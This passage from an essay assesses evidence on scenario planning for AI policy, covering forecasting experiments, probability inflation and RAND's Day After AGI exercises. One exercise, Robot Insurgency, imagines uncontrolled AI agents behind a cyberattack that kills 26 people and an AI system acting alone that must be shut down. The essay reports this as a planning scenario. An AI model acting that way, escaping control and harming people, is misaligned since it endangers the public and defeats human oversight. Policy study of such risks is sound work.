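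Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. People who answer the same questionnaire twice change some answers anyway, so the scenarios did not necessarily cause all of the changes. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the scenarios had an effect. At the seaport, each expert first worked through a single scenario. When experts changed their judgments of projects that the group had found useful in that scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. Random changes would not follow the scenario in this way. But the same experts had voted on which projects were useful, so the pattern partly reflects consistency with their own votes.

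It also shows the danger of considering only one scenario. These experts were supposed to give advice for the next 30 years, whatever happened, but many changed it to suit the one future they had just spent a morning discussing. An official who reads only *AI 2027* could likewise plan for only that future.

Scenarios may also help people abandon a plan that has stopped working. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) reports a business simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined several futures switched more readily because they came to believe in a new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing before. Monitor-and-adapt planning requires something similar of officials. But the simulation was designed to reward change, whereas an official who abandoned a sound cyber programme after one bad year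 would be worse off.

### Do the choices turn out better?

*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports an experiment in an invented market, where the researchers knew the best decision and could score participants' decisions against it. They asked 68 business students to forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets and decide how many of each to make. Demand for each product varied randomly around 125 units. One group saw only a graph of past demand. The others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic story about each product, in either mild or strong language.

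| | No scenarios | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error (units) | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Expected total sales (units) | 665 | 628 | 643 |

The best possible production plan would have sold 696 units, so the students who read scenarios ended up further from it than those who didn't. They seem to have believed whichever story matched the latest sales and discounted the other. For products with steadier demand, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 1.1 units for every unit that last week's sales were above average, while students with scenarios raised theirs by about 1.5. Yet the students rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting at more than 4 out of 5.

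Those ratings cast doubt on studies that ask people how well they decided. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. This objection applies less to the experiment's other finding, that scenarios made students less sensitive to how a choice was worded.

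The phone market isn't a case of deep uncertainty, however. Past demand was a very good predictor of the following week's demand, and a standard forecasting program had an average error of only 10.7 units. The experiment shows that stories can do harm where a forecast would work well, but the cyber official has no 20-week record of what happens when AI surpasses human experts to base a forecast on.

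*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) tested how well people forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in 2011. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures but warned them against expecting too much change. Probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

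The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50–50 guess on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. The table shows the average scores of people who worked alone, saw other people's forecasts or worked in teams, on questions open for at least a month.

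| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training beat no training over the whole year, but nearly all the gain in this table came in the first week, when forecasters had the least information. Probability training did better than scenario training throughout. This suggests that scenarios can help planners in the early stage of a problem but are a poor substitute for estimates. Still, the tournament scored forecasts a few months ahead, and a good plan for AI doesn't have to depend on an accurate forecast.

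Evidence from organisations is weaker. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which firms that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but successful firms may have more money to spend on planning. Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023) believed that their paper, *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, was the first to measure how scenarios affect decision quality in technology development.

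### Why vivid stories mislead

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who also worked on the forecasting tournament, had earlier tried scenario exercises on political experts. Econlib (2006) recounts that he asked them to imagine different ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Each story had made its own outcome seem more likely without making the others seem less likely, and the experts had raised their estimates for events that never happened. The effect was strongest among open-minded specialists in the subject, whom a government would most want to invite to a workshop.

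Such inflation could change a budget. Suppose a UK minister reads detailed stories about all three futures in the loss table and then gives slow progress 50%, continued progress 50% and take-off 58%. Taken alone, the figure for take-off favours the full programme. Dividing each number by 1.58 makes them add up to 100% and reduces take-off to 37%, which favours the response team. This correction is crude, because the most frightening story may have inflated the minister's estimate more than the others did. But similar corrections have helped intelligence analysts, who also gave inconsistent probabilities when a question was split into parts. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that methods that began by making each analyst's probabilities consistent reduced average error by 61%.

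In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) think fictional scenarios can help governments anticipate how AI will affect security, but only if planners guard against several biases. Readers tend to find a longer story more believable when its details fit together, although each added event makes the story less likely. Fear makes people neglect probability altogether. Officials who commission a story about one threat may then judge every later estimate against it.

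Montgomery and Nelson also give historical examples from policy. In 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Planning for such an attack encouraged governments to keep missiles ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. President Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. Montgomery and Nelson therefore want scenario writers to change as little about the present as possible and to avoid assuming sudden technical breakthroughs.

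They cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, as a useful scenario. It showed that hospitals could not take in a sudden wave of patients. They also think planners who rely on probabilities tend to round small ones down to zero, as US agencies did with warnings before 11 September 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons.

Defenders of scenario planning can answer that Montgomery and Nelson are describing its misuse. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a way to prepare without trying to predict, using several contrasting futures. This addresses the danger of fixing on one story, and Montgomery and Nelson also recommend a diverse set, but it doesn't address Tetlock's result, because his experts considered many futures and inflated the probabilities of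 them all. A disclaimer that the scenarios aren't predictions is unlikely to help much either. Planners can protect themselves better by collecting probabilities before anyone reads the scenarios, or by asking only whether a probability is above a break-even point.

Scenarios that stay close to the present can also miss what happens. In mathematics, AI appears to have passed the lowest level GO-Science gave for 2030 within months of publication. In a fast-moving field, a set needs at least one scenario that departs further from the present than Montgomery and Nelson advise.

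### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND uses scenarios to find out what a government would lack in an AI crisis. In its Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the US president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players receive a briefing on a crisis 12 to 18 months away, discuss what to recommend, and then learn of a new development, which usually makes the crisis worse. Notetakers record the questions central to the discussion and the tools and plans the players wished they had.

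*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs held in 2025 with 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven at principal level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a crisis over China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants.

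| Scenario | Crisis | What the response depended on | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI in a year, then a US company says it has AGI | Whether the claims are true, and whether being first gives a lasting advantage | Ways to check technical claims and work with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and uncontrolled AI agents prove to be behind it | Who is responsible | Rapid analysis of AI systems, backup infrastructure and a response plan |
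| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic while others seek similar weapons | How much AI adds to biological threats, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular groups | Biological surveillance, early warning and better intelligence |

In all three exercises, the players wanted to find out faster what was happening. In Robot Insurgency, their response depended on who was responsible for the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If an AI system had acted alone, they wanted China's help to shut down networks before it spread. The government could not easily do both, so the players also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating compromised data centres. Relations with China also divided players in Two Moonshots. Those most worried about safety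 were willing to give up some of the US lead for an understanding with Beijing.

Players asked for better information partly because of how the exercise was designed. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first half of Robot Insurgency, so players were almost bound to ask for it. Other gaps are more revealing because players discovered them while trying to act. In every run of that scenario, they wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do so selectively, since private companies own most of the systems and many robots come from abroad. Such a gap can exist even if the players' strategy was poor.

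The exercises can't show whether the players decided well. Nobody knows the correct response to a rogue AI system, no comparison group tackled the same crisis without the briefing, and the story ends before any recommendation has consequences. Players could also ask for new capabilities without paying for them. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future groups some of the tools that earlier ones requested, such as rapid attribution, to see how much they help. RAND could turn this into an experiment by giving a tool to four of eight groups, chosen at random, and having outside experts score the recommendations without knowing which groups had it. If the tool made no difference, all four groups with it would outscore all four without it only once in 70 times. Detecting a smaller benefit would take many more runs.

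### Have AI scenarios changed a policy?

Nobody appears to have documented a government policy that changed because of a set of AI scenarios. The UK's set is the most likely source of an example, but it is less than six months old. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the government's chief scientific adviser wants departments to use the set as a shared baseline. GO-Science recommends that they test their plans against each scenario, look for changes that help in several, and decide what to monitor. The Department of Health and Social Care's adapted version shows that the scenarios reached at least one department, but not that they changed a decision there.

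The article lists no GO-Science recommendation that departments record what they changed. If officials wrote down their preferred plan before and after each test, as the freight experts did, GO-Science could at least count the changes and follow up on the results.

Companies offer more examples, though they are hard to interpret. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* says a scenario about a deregulated global market persuaded UPS to invest in retail locations. Phadnis and colleagues describe Shell's response to the 1973 oil crisis as the success that made scenario planning famous. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* says Shell's first scenarios, one of which anticipated the price rise, were ignored because too few top leaders had taken part. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*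 calls such success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" and recommends studying failures.

In 2005, planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote scenarios in which private companies and other countries played a large part in human spaceflight. The centre's leaders thought commercial spaceflight was unrealistic, so they rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006 and wrote their own. Chermack and colleagues report that the centre nevertheless adopted the idea of linking NASA with outside partners, and they credit the scenario process. But the rise of private space companies might have led to the same change without that process.

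### Getting scenarios into decisions

Practitioners mostly blame failures on what happens after the scenarios are written. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes a US water utility whose operational managers did not know what to do with the scenarios they received. When someone proposed a similar exercise ten years later, few were interested. At a transport company, senior managers enjoyed imagining the future of electric trucks but hesitated to show the results to their executives because one engineer feared they would look like fiction.

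The article recommends involving senior leaders from the start and connecting scenarios to the organisation's ordinary planning. Shell had to train staff and redesign its planning system before the method took hold. The article also recommends investing in stages and watching for signs of change. At the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, 15 experts reviewed about 100 signals each quarter and passed the 20 to 30 most relevant on for debate with managers. The agency adjusted its logistics strategy after noticing that businesses were adopting radio tracking tags more slowly.

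Requiring organisations to use scenarios may achieve little by itself. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of 24 large Australian companies that reported on climate scenarios. Most gave few details about how they had built the scenarios or how the results had influenced strategy, and only some showed a concrete change in investment or risk management. A government that ordered every department to test its plans against AI scenarios could likewise get reports that lack detail and often show no concrete change in decisions.

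An organisation might get more from scenario planning if it first finds out which departments are ready to change. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and finds that interviews before the exercise can help show how receptive an organisation is. Warning signs include managers who defend a failing strategy, put off a difficult choice or leave it to someone else.
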